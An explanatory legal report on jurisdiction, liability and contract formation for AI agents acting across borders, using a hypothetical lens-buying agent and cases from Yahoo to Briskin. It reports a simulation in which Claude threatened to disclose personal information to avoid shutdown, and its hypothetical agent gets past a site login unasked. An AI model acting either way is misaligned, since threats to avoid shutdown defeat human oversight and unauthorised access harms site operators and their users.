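# Jurisdiction and accountability for AI agents acting across borders

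## One user, one agent, many countries

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions with little human review of each step. Its user is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Because agents work over the internet, one instruction typed in one country can lead within minutes to messages, purchases and logins in a dozen others. Regulators, courts and police belong to particular states, and each state writes its own rules on privacy, trade and computer crime. The law of jurisdiction settles how far those rules and institutions reach. For an agent, the questions are which states may regulate what it did, which court may hear a complaint, whose law that court applies, who has to pay or face punishment, and whether anyone can make a person abroad comply.

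*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) finds that the debate over AI liability is still confined mainly to national regimes, although companies deploy AI worldwide and run it on infrastructure that crosses borders.

### The agent and the people behind it

There is no agreed test for what counts as an agent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used products and required four properties of each. The system had to do most of a task without continuous input from the user. It had to work towards a broad goal, which in practice meant at least three uses of software tools without step-by-step instructions. It had to change things outside the conversation, and so needed write access to a computer. And it had to cope with vague instructions and new tasks. (The related term "agentic AI" is not a synonym: DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a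 paper from a joint forum of four UK regulators, reserves it for systems of interacting agents.)

An agent's ability to change things outside the conversation matters most for jurisdiction. A chatbot that recommends a lens affects the person reading the answer, while an agent that orders the lens also affects a shop and a bank. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) examined eight scenarios and found that in every scenario the agent's external effects determined which rules applied, not its internal design.

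An agent's work involves several parties, often in different countries. The model developer trains the general-purpose AI that the agent uses. The provider builds a product around that model, adding tools and an interface, and offers it under its own name. A host runs the software on its computers. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, though the EU AI Act excludes personal, non-professional use. A company that deploys an agent for its customers is a separate party from the user the agent acts for, while a business that uses an agent for itself is both deployer and user. The recipient is the person who gets the agent's message or the operator of the site it visits.

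The company whose name is on an agent often did not train the model behind it. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini, three model families from American companies, so an agent sold from Paris or Seoul may well run on an American model. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that the model's developer has the most technical expertise, while the provider and deployer know the setting better. Some risks appear only after a provider has combined the model with particular tools, and the model's developer cannot fully foresee them. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) notes that an agent may also pass part of its task, while working, to people or to other agents that have different developers and users.

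### The three powers of a state

International lawyers split a state's jurisdiction into three powers, because different rules limit each. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) takes its definitions from the Restatement, an influential summary of American foreign relations law. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make law for persons, property or conduct. Adjudicative jurisdiction is the power to apply law to persons or things, chiefly through courts and administrative tribunals. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to compel people to obey the law.

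Under the 1987 *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a state may regulate conduct that takes place in substantial part on its territory, conduct abroad that has or is meant to have a substantial effect there, what its nationals do anywhere, and certain acts against its security. Several states can easily satisfy these conditions for the same act, and the list does not rank them. The 1987 edition also said that a state must not regulate where doing so would be unreasonable. Ryngaert recounts how the 2018 edition demoted that limit from a rule of international law to a guide for reading American statutes. At the international level, only a requirement of "genuine connection" remains. Ryngaert finds it underdefined because some territorial links are very thin, and gives the example of a payment that touches the United States only because an American bank clears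 the dollars.

A state can normally enforce its laws only within its own borders. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927, which arose after a French steamer collided with a Turkish one on the high seas, killing several Turkish nationals. Turkey was able to prosecute the French officer of the watch because his ship then docked in Constantinople, where Turkish authorities arrested him. The Permanent Court of International Justice found that Turkey had broken no rule by prosecuting him, but it also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it.

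Britain is in a dispute with 4chan, an American web forum, over the UK's Online Safety Act, which imposes duties on services available to people in Britain, wherever the company is. Ofcom, the regulator, asked 4chan for information in 2025, did not get it, and fined the company £20,000 that October. According to Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026), the regulator fined it another £450,000 in March 2026 for missing age checks, plus £70,000 for two other breaches. Britain had thus made a law that covered 4chan, and a British authority had applied it to the company and set a penalty. 4chan disputes that the law can bind it at all. Even if the law can, Britain would have difficulty collecting the fines because 4chan has nothing in the country to seize.

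4chan sued in an American court to end the matter, but a federal judge in Washington dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026 because foreign government agencies are generally immune from suit in American courts (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). The judge did not decide whether Ofcom could collect. To do so, Ofcom would most likely have to go to an American court, and American courts need not enforce foreign penal judgments.

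Few other providers have paid their fines either. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's director for online safety, told a House of Lords committee in October that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2 per cent of that amount. Where a company has British assets, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. Elsewhere, it has to find the assets and someone to serve with papers, and a foreign court may not recognise the British judgment. Large companies will probably pay more often, since Ofcom began with small, risky services that are mostly overseas, and Griffiths expects bigger firms to pay.

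*Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, accepting that if foreign courts get in the way, "we won't be able to recover that money". Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, and the title overstates a conditional remark about fines. Ofcom can still ask a British court to make internet providers block a site in Britain, or to make payment companies and advertisers stop doing business with it. For now, it can do so only while a service is breaking its safety duties, and an unpaid fine alone is not enough.

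### Regulators, private claims and prosecutions

4chan's case is a matter of public regulation, in which an authority applies its state's rules to a company or person. In a private dispute, one party seeks money or a court order against another, as when a shop sues over an unpaid bill. In criminal law, the state prosecutes, and the outcome may be prison. A single act can fall under all three. If someone breaks into a customer database, a privacy regulator may investigate, the database's owner may sue and the police may bring charges.

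These fields treat foreign law differently. Regulators and criminal courts generally apply only their own state's law, but a judge in Ontario may decide a private dispute under Japanese law. States also typically refuse to enforce one another's penal, tax and regulatory rules, while they recognise many foreign judgments between private parties. An unpaid shopkeeper may therefore have a better chance of collecting abroad than a regulator does.

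Private international law, also known as conflict of laws, deals with private disputes. *Private International Law and Artificial Intelligence* defines it as the rules that determine which country's law applies to a cross-border contract or tort (a civil wrong, such as carelessly damaging someone's property). In its wider sense, it also determines which court may hear the case and whether other countries will recognise the judgment. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that the EU handles choice of court and choice of law in separate regulations, Brussels I Recast for the court and Rome I for the law that applies to contracts.

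Most rules of private international law are national or regional. Treppoz (2026) explains in *Deepfakes and Private International Law* that French and Italian courts use the same EU rules on jurisdiction when the defendant is in a member state, but apply their own national rules when the defendant is American. Whether Europeans can sue an American AI company in their home country may therefore depend on which country that is.

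### A search for camera lenses

Suppose a user in Toronto tells an agent to find and buy some camera lenses. A California company made the agent, which runs on servers in Ireland. The agent scrapes (automatically copies) listings from websites in twelve countries, writes to 400 private sellers in Germany and Brazil, and buys from a shop in Japan. It also gets past a login on an Australian site. The user asked for lenses but gave no instructions about any of these steps.

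Lawyers call a fact that ties an event to a country a connecting factor. The agent's four acts have these:

| Act | User | Provider | Servers | Recipient | Where damage may arise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping listings | Canada | United States | Ireland | Website operators in twelve countries | Those twelve countries, and wherever people named in the listings live |
| Writing to sellers | Canada | United States | Ireland | 400 people in Germany and Brazil | Germany and Brazil |
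| Buying lenses | Canada | United States | Ireland | A shop in Japan | Japan if the shop goes unpaid; Canada if the wrong lenses arrive |
| Getting past a login | Canada | United States | Ireland | A site operator in Australia | Australia, and wherever the site's account holders live |

No row points to a single country. Canada, the United States and Ireland are linked to everything the agent did, but the sellers, the shop and the Australian site are in other countries. Between twelve and nineteen countries have some connection to one person's shopping, depending on how many of the seven named in the example are also among the twelve.

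A connection does not by itself give a country the power to regulate, and some of these connections are much stronger than others. For the login, Australia can point to an effect on its territory, Canada to the place where the user gave the instruction, and the United States to its company. Ireland can point to the computing that happened there, but the provider or its host chose Ireland, and the user may never have heard of it. Ireland's connection looks much like Ryngaert's dollar payment. As for the messages, it is far from obvious that a few hundred unwanted emails, split between two countries, have a "substantial" effect on either. And if Australia regulates the login and its courts give judgment, it may have the same trouble with enforcement that Ofcom has now, because the user's bank account is in Toronto and the company's is in California.

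It is also unsettled who should choose among the factors. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists much the same candidates as the table: where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is, and where the affected people are. It leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which of these counts.

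### What an agent changes

A website can also reach people in twelve countries, but only when they visit it. Its owner chooses the languages, currencies and delivery areas, and can block visitors from countries whose laws the owner wants to avoid. Those choices are evidence of whom the owner meant to deal with. An agent, by contrast, visits other people's sites, and may choose which ones partway through a task.

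A human assistant running the same errand would have been slower, but would have known that some of the sellers were in Brazil. The assistant could have stopped at the Australian login, or gone on and later explained to a court why. A court could also fine or jail the assistant. None of this applies to a software agent. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, observes that agents are not legal persons, yet can do things that would be a civil or criminal wrong if a human did them. Kolt also sees difficulty in holding the human behind an agent vicariously liable, as an employer is for an employee.

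The user may have no idea which countries the agent dealt with. The DRCF warns that when agents compare offers, accept terms and pay almost at once, users may struggle to follow what is happening. A person in Toronto who receives a parcel and a receipt from Japan has no reason to think about Australia. The DRCF's four member regulators agree that existing UK law continues to apply to agents. That helps a British regulator, but it does not help the user work out which country's law applies to what the agent did.

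An agent may also do something that nobody chose. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic told its model Claude to run an office vending machine at a profit. By the end of the month the machine had lost money, and Claude had repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost. A later version, at the offices of the Wall Street Journal, lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. People could easily talk the agent into bad deals, so it did not do all of this unprompted, but neither Anthropic nor the newspaper had intended to buy fish. In a separate simulation, Claude was told to promote American industrial competitiveness. When it learned that managers at the simulated company planned to shut it down, it threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan.

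This matters because much of the law depends on what someone intended or could have foreseen. Perhaps nobody in Toronto or California wanted anything from the Australian site except a price. Interface asks whether the user in such a case should have written a more careful instruction or the developer should have built an agent that handles ambiguous instructions better. Standards of reasonable care do not yet give a clear answer.

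The people an agent contacts know the least about who is behind it. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined do not, by default, disclose to third parties that they are AI. A seller in Germany who gets a question about a lens may not realise that software wrote it, let alone that the software ran in Ireland for someone in Canada. Because the seller cannot fill in the user, provider and server columns of the table, it is hard to work out whom to sue, or where. One proposed remedy is agent identifiers, which are codes or signed credentials that identify who is behind an agent.

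Businesses face a similar problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an agent working across company boundaries deals with counterparties whose systems, policies and legal arrangements its deployer does not control. It cites a payments industry association's July 2026 report that the Asia-Pacific region had no agreed standard for who is liable when an agent exceeds its mandate. Some banks have begun to block outside agents from their customers' accounts.

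## 1996–2026: Reaching foreign websites, senders and sellers

Readers in every country can open a web page as soon as its owner publishes it. In the mid-1990s this seemed a serious problem for law, and for a few years lawyers argued about whether states could govern the internet at all. States proved able to, though far less evenly than their statutes suggest. If someone complained today about the Toronto user's agent, courts would start from the rules developed between 1996 and 2026.

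### Whether states could govern the internet

*Law And Borders* (Johnson and Post, 1996) argued that geography no longer made sense as a basis for law online. Physical borders had worked because a government controlled what happened inside them, most effects of an act fell nearby, and anyone who crossed one knew that the rules might change. On the internet, a message cost the same and arrived as fast whatever the distance, and sender and recipient often could not tell where the other was. A website in Brazil had no more effect on Brazilians than one in Belgium did. Minnesota's attorney general had claimed the power to regulate a foreign gambling site because a Minnesotan could open it. By that reasoning, Johnson and Post pointed out, Singapore or Iraq could regulate any American company with a web page, and every site would fall under every country's law.

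They proposed that the law treat cyberspace as a separate place, with the login screen as its border. The people who ran and used online services would make the rules there. States would defer to those rules out of comity, the respect one country's institutions show for another's laws, unless the rules harmed the vital interests of people who never went online.

Goldsmith (1998), in *Against Cyberanarchy*, replied that the sceptics were comparing the internet with a world of tidy borders that had disappeared decades earlier. One of his examples was a US Supreme Court case about London reinsurers who had jointly refused to sell certain cover to American insurers. English law allowed this, but the court applied American antitrust law because the refusal had substantial effects in the United States. Under this "effects test", a state may act against conduct abroad that affects its territory.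 Goldsmith accepted that such rulings spill over into other countries, but thought this unavoidable as long as countries make their own laws and trade with each other. He also doubted that online communities could govern themselves, because much of the harm falls on outsiders who never agreed to their rules, such as a person defamed by a chat-room user.

Goldsmith's account of enforcement has held up best. Tobago can pass a law that claims to bind the whole world, but it can enforce that law only against people who are in Tobago or own something there, whose home courts will carry out its judgments, or whom other states will extradite. Most website owners therefore have little to fear from most countries. A state that cannot reach the foreign source can still act on people and equipment at home, such as users, internet providers and the banks that handle payments. Ofcom, for example, can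 ask a British court to have a site blocked. Johnson and Post expected such measures to fail, and on the whole they were too pessimistic.

Their worry about too many laws at once is harder to dismiss. Goldsmith replied that no country had yet imposed liability on a publisher for unforeseen effects in a place the publisher did not know it was reaching. He also predicted that publishers would get better at controlling where their information went. Post (2002), in *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"*, answered that scale matters, because a world in which nearly every transaction crosses a border is different from one in which a few do. One shopping errand that touches twelve to nineteen countries looks more like the world Post described than the one Goldsmith did.

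### The cases, from Zippo to Shopify

The main alternative to the effects test is the targeting test, under which a state may act only if the foreign party aimed its activity at that state. American courts have a test that they call an effects test, but it is largely a targeting test, because the defendant must have "expressly aimed" an intentional act at the state and known that the harm would fall there. It comes from a 1984 case in which a Californian entertainer sued over an article that journalists had written in Florida.

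The first widely copied rule for websites came from a federal trial court in Pennsylvania in 1997. Zippo, which makes cigarette lighters there, sued Zippo Dot Com, a Californian news service, over its use of the name. The court put websites on a sliding scale. Owners could be sued in a state if they knowingly and repeatedly made contracts with its residents through a site and sent them files, but not if the site only displayed information. Between those extremes, the answer depended on how interactive and commercial the site was. About 3,000 Pennsylvanians had subscribed to the news service, so the case went ahead. Enforcement would have been simple, because the American Constitution obliges each state to honour the judgments of the others, a duty that countries don't owe each other.

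The Zippo scale has become less useful because almost every site is now interactive. It also dealt only with American states. The first famous clash between countries came three years later.

In April 2000 LICRA, a French association that campaigns against racism and antisemitism, and a French union of Jewish students sued Yahoo in Paris because users of yahoo.com were auctioning Nazi memorabilia. French criminal law forbids the display of such objects. Yahoo replied that its site was for Americans, that its servers were in the United States, and that the First Amendment would stop any American court from enforcing a French order. The County Court of Paris, in its *Interim Court Order* (2000), agreed that the auction site was mainly for Americans, judging by its language, currency, payment methods and delivery terms. But it found that displaying the objects in France was an offence there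 and harmed the two associations. It also found that Yahoo knew when it had French visitors, because it showed them advertisements in French. The judge therefore based jurisdiction mainly on the effects in France and partly on Yahoo's targeting of French users. He held that the court could not refuse the case just because its order might be hard to enforce in America.

Yahoo had also said that it could not keep French users out. The judge asked three experts whether it could, including Vinton Cerf, a designer of the internet's basic protocols. They worked from IP addresses, the numbers that identify connected computers. The French association of access providers estimated that about 79 per cent of its members' connections had addresses recognisable as French, and its members served 87 per cent of people who connected from home. Together these figures gave an estimate that about 70 per cent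 of French users could be identified by their addresses. Many of the rest were customers of companies such as AOL, who appeared to be in Virginia because their traffic went through a network there. Two of the experts thought that asking the remaining visitors to declare their nationality would raise the figure to nearly 90 per cent.

The court gave Yahoo three months to comply and set a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day after that. Yahoo did not appeal. It asked a Californian court to declare that the orders had no force in the United States, and in 2001 it won. Earlier that year it had banned the sale of items that glorify hateful groups, for reasons it said were unrelated to the French case. A few forbidden items, including copies of *Mein Kampf*, stayed on sale.

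The associations appealed the American ruling to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006), the court dismissed Yahoo's suit without deciding whether an American court could enforce the French orders. Eight of the eleven judges thought that California had power over the associations, but three of those eight thought the dispute premature. Together with the three judges who found no such power, they formed a majority for dismissal. The French court had never imposed the penalty, and the associations said that they would not ask for it while Yahoo kept to its new policy, though they would not give up the right to ask. They collected no penalty but got most of what they wanted. Yahoo's own explanation may be true, but it had a subsidiary in Paris that made a French penalty a credible threat, whereas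 4chan has nothing comparable in Britain.

*Dow Jones v Gutnick* (2002) is the strongest statement of the effects view. Joseph Gutnick, a Melbourne businessman, sued the American publisher Dow Jones over an article in *Barron's* that subscribers could read online. Dow Jones argued that it had published the article in New Jersey, where its servers were, and that a publisher needs one predictable law. The High Court of Australia held that defamation happens where it damages a reputation, which is ordinarily where a reader downloads the text. It made no difference that only about 1,700 of the site's 550,000 subscribers had paid with Australian cards. The judges were not much worried that publishers would face lawsuits in every country, since a claimant needs a reputation in the place and a judgment worth having. Dow Jones, which did business in Australia, settled in 2004 for A$580,000 in damages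 and costs.

The EU's highest court went the other way for consumer contracts. Under EU rules, a consumer may sue a trader at home, and the trader may sue the consumer only there, if the trader "directs" its activities to the consumer's country. In December 2010 the court decided two Austrian cases on what that means for a website. Peter Pammer, an Austrian, had booked a voyage on a German freighter through a website and refused to board because the ship did not match its description. In the other case a German guest had booked rooms at the Hotel Alpenhof in Austria by email after seeing its site, and left without paying. The court held that it is not enough for consumers to be able to open a site. There must be evidence, from before the contract, that the trader was minded to deal with consumers in that country. It gave a list of possible signs, which is not exhaustive:

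- the activity is international by nature, as tourism often is;
- the site gives directions from other countries to the trader's premises;
- customers can use a language or currency that is not the usual one in the trader's country, and can book in that language;
- the telephone number has an international code;
- the trader pays a search service to help consumers abroad find the site;
- the web address ends in something other than the trader's own country code, such as ".com";
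- the site mentions customers from several countries.

Neither an email address nor the use of the trader's usual language is evidence that a trader is targeting consumers abroad. The court sent both cases back for the Austrian courts to apply the list. Three years later, in *Emrek*, it added that the consumer need not have relied on any of these signs. A German had heard of a car dealer from acquaintances and bought a used car from him just across the French border. He had never seen the dealer's website, but he could still use it as evidence of the dealer's intentions.

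American courts have recently moved towards a looser idea of targeting. Brandon Briskin, a Californian, used his phone to buy sportswear from an online shop that processed orders through Shopify, a Canadian company. He said Shopify had put tracking software on his phone without his consent and used the data to profile him. Shopify answered that it operates nationwide and had not singled out California. A trial judge dismissed the case in May 2022 and three appeal judges agreed in November 2023, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a free-market legal group. In April 2025 a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision by ten votes to one, Reuters reported in *Shopify must face data privacy lawsuit in US* (2025).

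*Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the opinions at length. The majority dropped its earlier requirement that a company treat a state differently from the rest of the country. Otherwise, it reasoned, a business could direct its activities at all fifty states and escape the courts of each. Contacts are now enough if they are the platform's "own choice" and not "random, isolated, or fortuitous". Shopify allegedly knew from location data that Briskin was in California before it took his payment. The dissenting judge objected that companies would now have to deliberately avoid a state by blocking its residents.

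The ruling's reach is unclear. Goldman thinks it might cover only companies that know where a customer is and complete a sale or, at its broadest, any website that places a file on a Californian's device. Goldman dislikes both readings but concedes that courts had long let people sue online retailers wherever the retailers made sales.

Goldman's *The Ninth Circuit Wrecked Internet Jurisdiction Law…And For What?* reports that the trial judge dismissed Briskin's claims in January 2026 but allowed him to amend them. Briskin had bought the clothes in 2019 and assumed that practices he read about in 2021 were already in place. Shopify had also required shops to get their customers' consent, which counted against any intent to eavesdrop. The result seems fairly ordinary, though Goldman sees it as an embarrassment for the appeals court. A court decides early on whether it may hear a case, mostly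 on what the claimant alleges, and the defendant can still win there later.

The US Supreme Court has never settled what counts as contact with a state over the internet. Meta asked it to in its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026). Vermont had sued Meta, which has no office there, for designing Instagram to be addictive to teenagers. Vermont's highest court let the suit go ahead, largely because Meta makes money from the attention of Vermonters. Meta counted at least four other courts that also reason from a company's business model, and three federal appeals courts that give it little weight. Meta had an interest in making the disagreement look deep, but the Vermont judges had also called the question unresolved. In May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case without giving reasons, as Fortune (2026) reported, so the suit continues and the disagreement remains.

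### Messages

Anti-spam laws mostly avoid these arguments because they depend on where the computers are. Canada's 2010 law, in force since 2014, forbids commercial electronic messages unless the recipient has consented and the message includes the sender's name, contact details and a way to unsubscribe. This rule applies only if someone uses a computer in Canada to send or open the message, not if the message merely passes through Canadian equipment. A company in Lisbon that emails a list of addresses is covered as soon as one recipient opens the message in Winnipeg, even if the company wasn't targeting Canada, and it faces penalties of up to C$10 million per violation. However, a sender who reasonably expects a message to be opened in one of more than a hundred listed countries, including Germany, may follow that country's anti-spam rules instead.

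This law is hard to apply to the agent's 400 messages. The sellers opened them in Germany and Brazil, so the law applies only if a computer in Canada was used to send them. The agent ran in Ireland, but the user typed the instruction on a laptop in Toronto. Although the law covers anyone who causes or permits a message to be sent, it would be hard to argue that the laptop sent messages the user never saw. If the provider moved the agent to a data centre in Montreal, the messages would meet that condition, even though nothing would change for the user or the sellers.

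The user is probably safe anyway because of what the messages say. Canadian law counts an offer to buy as commercial, but exempts a message to someone engaged in commercial activity if it is solely an inquiry about that activity. A question about a lens that somebody has advertised should qualify. Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 2008 that a business's request to buy counts as advertising, just like an offer to sell, but that a company which publishes its contact details normally consents to ordinary purchase inquiries. That German rule doesn't apply to a person buying lenses for private use. The messages would become a legal problem if the agent did more than ask, for instance by offering the user's old camera in part exchange to 400 people who had shown no interest in one.

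Agencies cooperate on spam more easily than on most subjects, perhaps because hardly anyone defends it. Canada's anti-spam law lets its regulators share evidence with foreign counterparts under written arrangements. A 2006 US law lets the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, investigate on behalf of foreign agencies, and the two countries' regulators signed an agreement in 2016. A network founded in 2004 as the London Action Plan connects agencies in many more countries. In December 2015, the Canadian regulator used its first warrant under the Canadian law to take down a server in Toronto that was controlling Dorkbot, a network of infected computers. Foreign police forces and Microsoft took part, but the warrant applied because the server was in Canada. Such cooperation helps an agency identify a sender and ask the right foreign agency to act, but it does not give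 the agency any power abroad.

### Sellers

Consumer authorities have had more success against foreign traders than Ofcom has had with its fines. They succeeded largely as Goldsmith described, by acting against people and money in their own countries.

Payment controls are the clearest example of how a country can reach foreign sellers. For years American authorities could do little about offshore gambling companies that took bets from Americans. In October 2006 Congress made it a crime for gambling businesses to accept payments for unlawful online bets, and told banks and card companies to block such payments. PartyGaming, a poker company based in Gibraltar and listed in London, immediately stopped taking American players' money, although they had supplied most of its revenue. In 2009 it agreed to pay the United States $105 million in return for a promise not to prosecute. This approach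 worked best on companies with shareholders and a long-term business to protect. The blocking was far from complete, because some smaller operators carried on through disguised payments.

Inside the EU, a trader in one member state could mislead customers in other member states while its own regulator did nothing. A 2004 regulation set up the Consumer Protection Cooperation network, through which one national authority can ask another to investigate or stop a trader. The other authority must normally do so. Since 2020, a newer regulation has required every authority in the network to have certain powers, such as making test purchases under a false name, tracing payments and, as a last resort, having a website blocked. When a practice harms consumers in many countries, the authorities act together and the European Commission coordinates them. For the largest cases, the maximum fine under national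 law must be at least 4 per cent of the trader's turnover in the countries concerned.

Regulators can also pursue the marketplace that lists a product, which is useful when the seller is hardly worth pursuing, such as a one-product business in Shenzhen with no assets in Europe. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, a marketplace must collect a trader's name, address, identity document and payment details before it lets the trader sell to consumers in the EU, and must make an effort to check them. Small marketplaces are exempt. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, a marketplace has two working days to take down a dangerous product after an authority orders it to.

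Both laws also use local representatives. A platform that offers services in the EU without an establishment there must appoint a legal representative in a member state, and authorities can hold that representative liable for the platform's breaches. A platform counts as offering services in the EU only if it has a substantial connection to the EU, such as a significant number of users there or signs of targeting much like those in the *Alpenhof* list. Similarly, product law has since 2021 required toys, electronics and certain other goods sold in the EU to have a business there that is responsible for them, and the 2024 rules extended this to nearly all consumer products. That business keeps the safety documents and answers the authorities' questions.

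A representative gives an authority someone within its enforcement jurisdiction to serve papers on. But the representative may have no money, and for ordinary products it is mainly responsible for paperwork and cooperation. A foreign company can also fail to appoint one. The requirement works best when a state can respond by stopping something at a border or on a marketplace, and a parcel is easier to stop than a stream of messages. The EU has since included a similar requirement in its AI Act.

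Regulators have used these tools against Shein, the online fashion retailer founded in China. French inspectors checked its prices between October 2022 and August 2023 against the French rule that a seller must measure a discount from its lowest price in the previous 30 days. Of the offers they checked, 57 per cent were no cheaper than before and 11 per cent were price increases. On 26 May 2025 the Commission and the cooperation network notified Shein of a wider set of suspected breaches across the EU, including false discounts, fake purchase deadlines and misleading information about returns. They gave it a month to reply and offer changes. On 3 July France announced a fine of €40 million for the discounts and for environmental claims that Shein could not support. Shein accepted the fine and said it had corrected the problems the year before.

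Shein had good reasons to accept, because France had fined its Irish subsidiary, which is inside the EU, and Shein wanted to keep selling to French customers. Ofcom's small, mostly overseas targets have neither a subsidiary nor much revenue at stake. Data-protection authorities have had a similar experience with foreign companies that collect Europeans' data but sell nothing in Europe. How much business a foreign party stands to lose seems to predict compliance better than the wording of the law.

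### When the buyer's software comes to the shop

Courts developed the targeting test for traders who reach out to buyers, but an agent reaches out to the trader on the buyer's behalf. Suppose the Japanese shop has a site in Japanese, with prices in yen, an address ending in ".jp" and a local telephone number. Few people in Toronto would have bought from it without an agent. The agent reads Japanese, converts the price, and fills in the address of a forwarding company in Osaka that will send the parcel on, so the shop gains a foreign customer it did nothing to attract.

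By the *Alpenhof* list, the shop has directed its activities only to Japan. If the user had lived in Munich, EU rules would have allowed a claim in a German court even against a trader outside the EU, but only if the trader had directed its activities to Germany. The user would therefore probably have to sue in Japan. That seems fair to the shop, but it is harder on the buyer than it used to be. A foreign language and currency help a court decide which customers a shop was aiming at, and buyers used to recognize a foreign shop by the same signs. The agent removes those signs. It may list the Japanese shop alongside a German one, in German and with both prices in euros, even though the buyer could sue at home only over the purchase from the German shop.

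The test is easier for the buyer to meet when the shop did want foreign customers, even if the agent never noticed. If the site has an English version with an international telephone number, *Emrek* suggests that it does not matter that the agent read only a price file. It is less clear how the test applies to a shop that sets up a special connection through which agents can order. The nearest item on the list is paying a search service to bring in consumers from abroad. A connection that accepts delivery addresses in forty countries looks like targeting of those countries, but one that accepts only Japanese addresses does not look like targeting of consumers outside Japan, even if the agents that use it work for people everywhere.

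Some places have no targeting test. Ontario's consumer protection statute of 2002 covers a transaction if the consumer is in Ontario when it takes place, whatever the seller intended. The Toronto user therefore has Ontario's protections against the shop, at least on paper. But to collect on an Ontario judgment, the user would have to take it to a Japanese court, which would first ask whether the Ontario court had jurisdiction by Japanese standards. Nobody will do this for the price of a few lenses. The user's practical remedy is to ask the card company to reverse the payment, which again means relying on an intermediary at home.

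The shop is no better placed if it is the one that goes unpaid. Under Japanese rules in force since 2012, a business generally has to sue a consumer where the consumer lives, so the shop would have to sue in Canada, assuming that the agent's purchase binds the user at all. The shop could not easily have avoided this, because the agent connected from Ireland and would have got past a block on Canadian visitors. AOL posed the same problem in 2000. The Paris experts could locate most French users because most of them connected through French companies, but an agent's connection shows where its host is, which may be unrelated to where its user is. Goldsmith expected control over information to become easier, and it did for websites with human visitors, but it has become harder again for shops that agents visit, at least until agents reliably state whom they act for.

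With the 400 messages, the foreign parties are the recipients. The agent contacted particular people in Germany and Brazil, and a court deciding who had targeted those countries would have to choose between the user and the provider. The user asked for lenses and named no country, which is a good and fair defence under a strict targeting test. Under an effects test like the Australian court's in *Gutnick*, the user could be answerable wherever a message did harm, for example by falsely accusing a seller. That would be close to the case that Goldsmith said had not yet happened, in which someone is liable for unforeseen effects in an unknown country.

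The provider is harder to excuse because it built an agent that writes to strangers wherever it finds listings, and presumably meant it to work that way. Daniel Collins, one of the judges in *Briskin*, wrote that when an electronic system operates in a state as its makers intended, a court may attribute that conduct to those who deliberately intended it to reach there. A provider could answer that it aimed at no country in particular. Goldman says he could not tell his students whether aiming everywhere differs from aiming nowhere, and for a general-purpose agent, jurisdiction might depend entirely on that distinction. *Briskin* is about American states, and a German or Brazilian court need not follow it.

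A practical argument supports holding the provider to the looser test. Unlike the web publisher of 1998, who could not see its readers, an agent can usually tell where a seller is before it writes, because listings tend to give a town or a delivery area. The provider could therefore let users choose which countries the agent may contact, or exclude countries whose laws it cannot follow, at far less cost than Shopify would face in refusing Californians. If it does neither, its contacts with Germany look much more like its own choice than an accident. The argument is weaker when a listing gives no location, and it does not help a seller in Brazil who does not know which company to name in the claim.

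## 1999–2026: Contracts made by software

The Japanese shop can sue for its price, and the user can insist on the right lenses, only if the two have a contract. Contract law generally requires each side to show that it means to be bound, but nobody in Toronto ever agreed to anything with the shop. Legislatures largely solved this problem around 2000, when programs were far simpler, and in much of the world a contract made by software can now bind the people behind it. It is less settled how far a user is responsible for a deal that the software should not have made, and which country's law decides that.

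### Statutes for electronic agents

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts statutes for American states to adopt, finished the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in 1999. Every state except New York has enacted it. The Act defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means used to act independently, by starting an action or responding to electronic records without an individual's review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human, such as when someone orders from a shop's website. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms.

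The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset instructions. In their official comment, they nevertheless anticipated that programs able to learn and to rewrite their own instructions might appear while the Act was in force, and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. The comment also describes an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, so the word "agent" does not carry its usual legal meaning here of a person who can make contracts on another's behalf.

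The E-Sign Act, which Congress passed in 2000, also upholds contracts made by electronic agents, but only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Baker McKenzie, an international law firm, thinks the definition of an electronic agent is broad enough to cover modern AI agents, and reads the condition as leaving courts room to decide when attribution is appropriate. The condition probably makes little difference to routine purchases, but it could matter if a stranger hijacked the agent or if the agent bought something wildly unrelated to its task.

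Canada did the same. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, every Canadian jurisdiction has had a version of the UN's 1996 model law on electronic commerce since the early 2000s. Ontario's version expressly allows electronic agents to form contracts with individuals or with each other.

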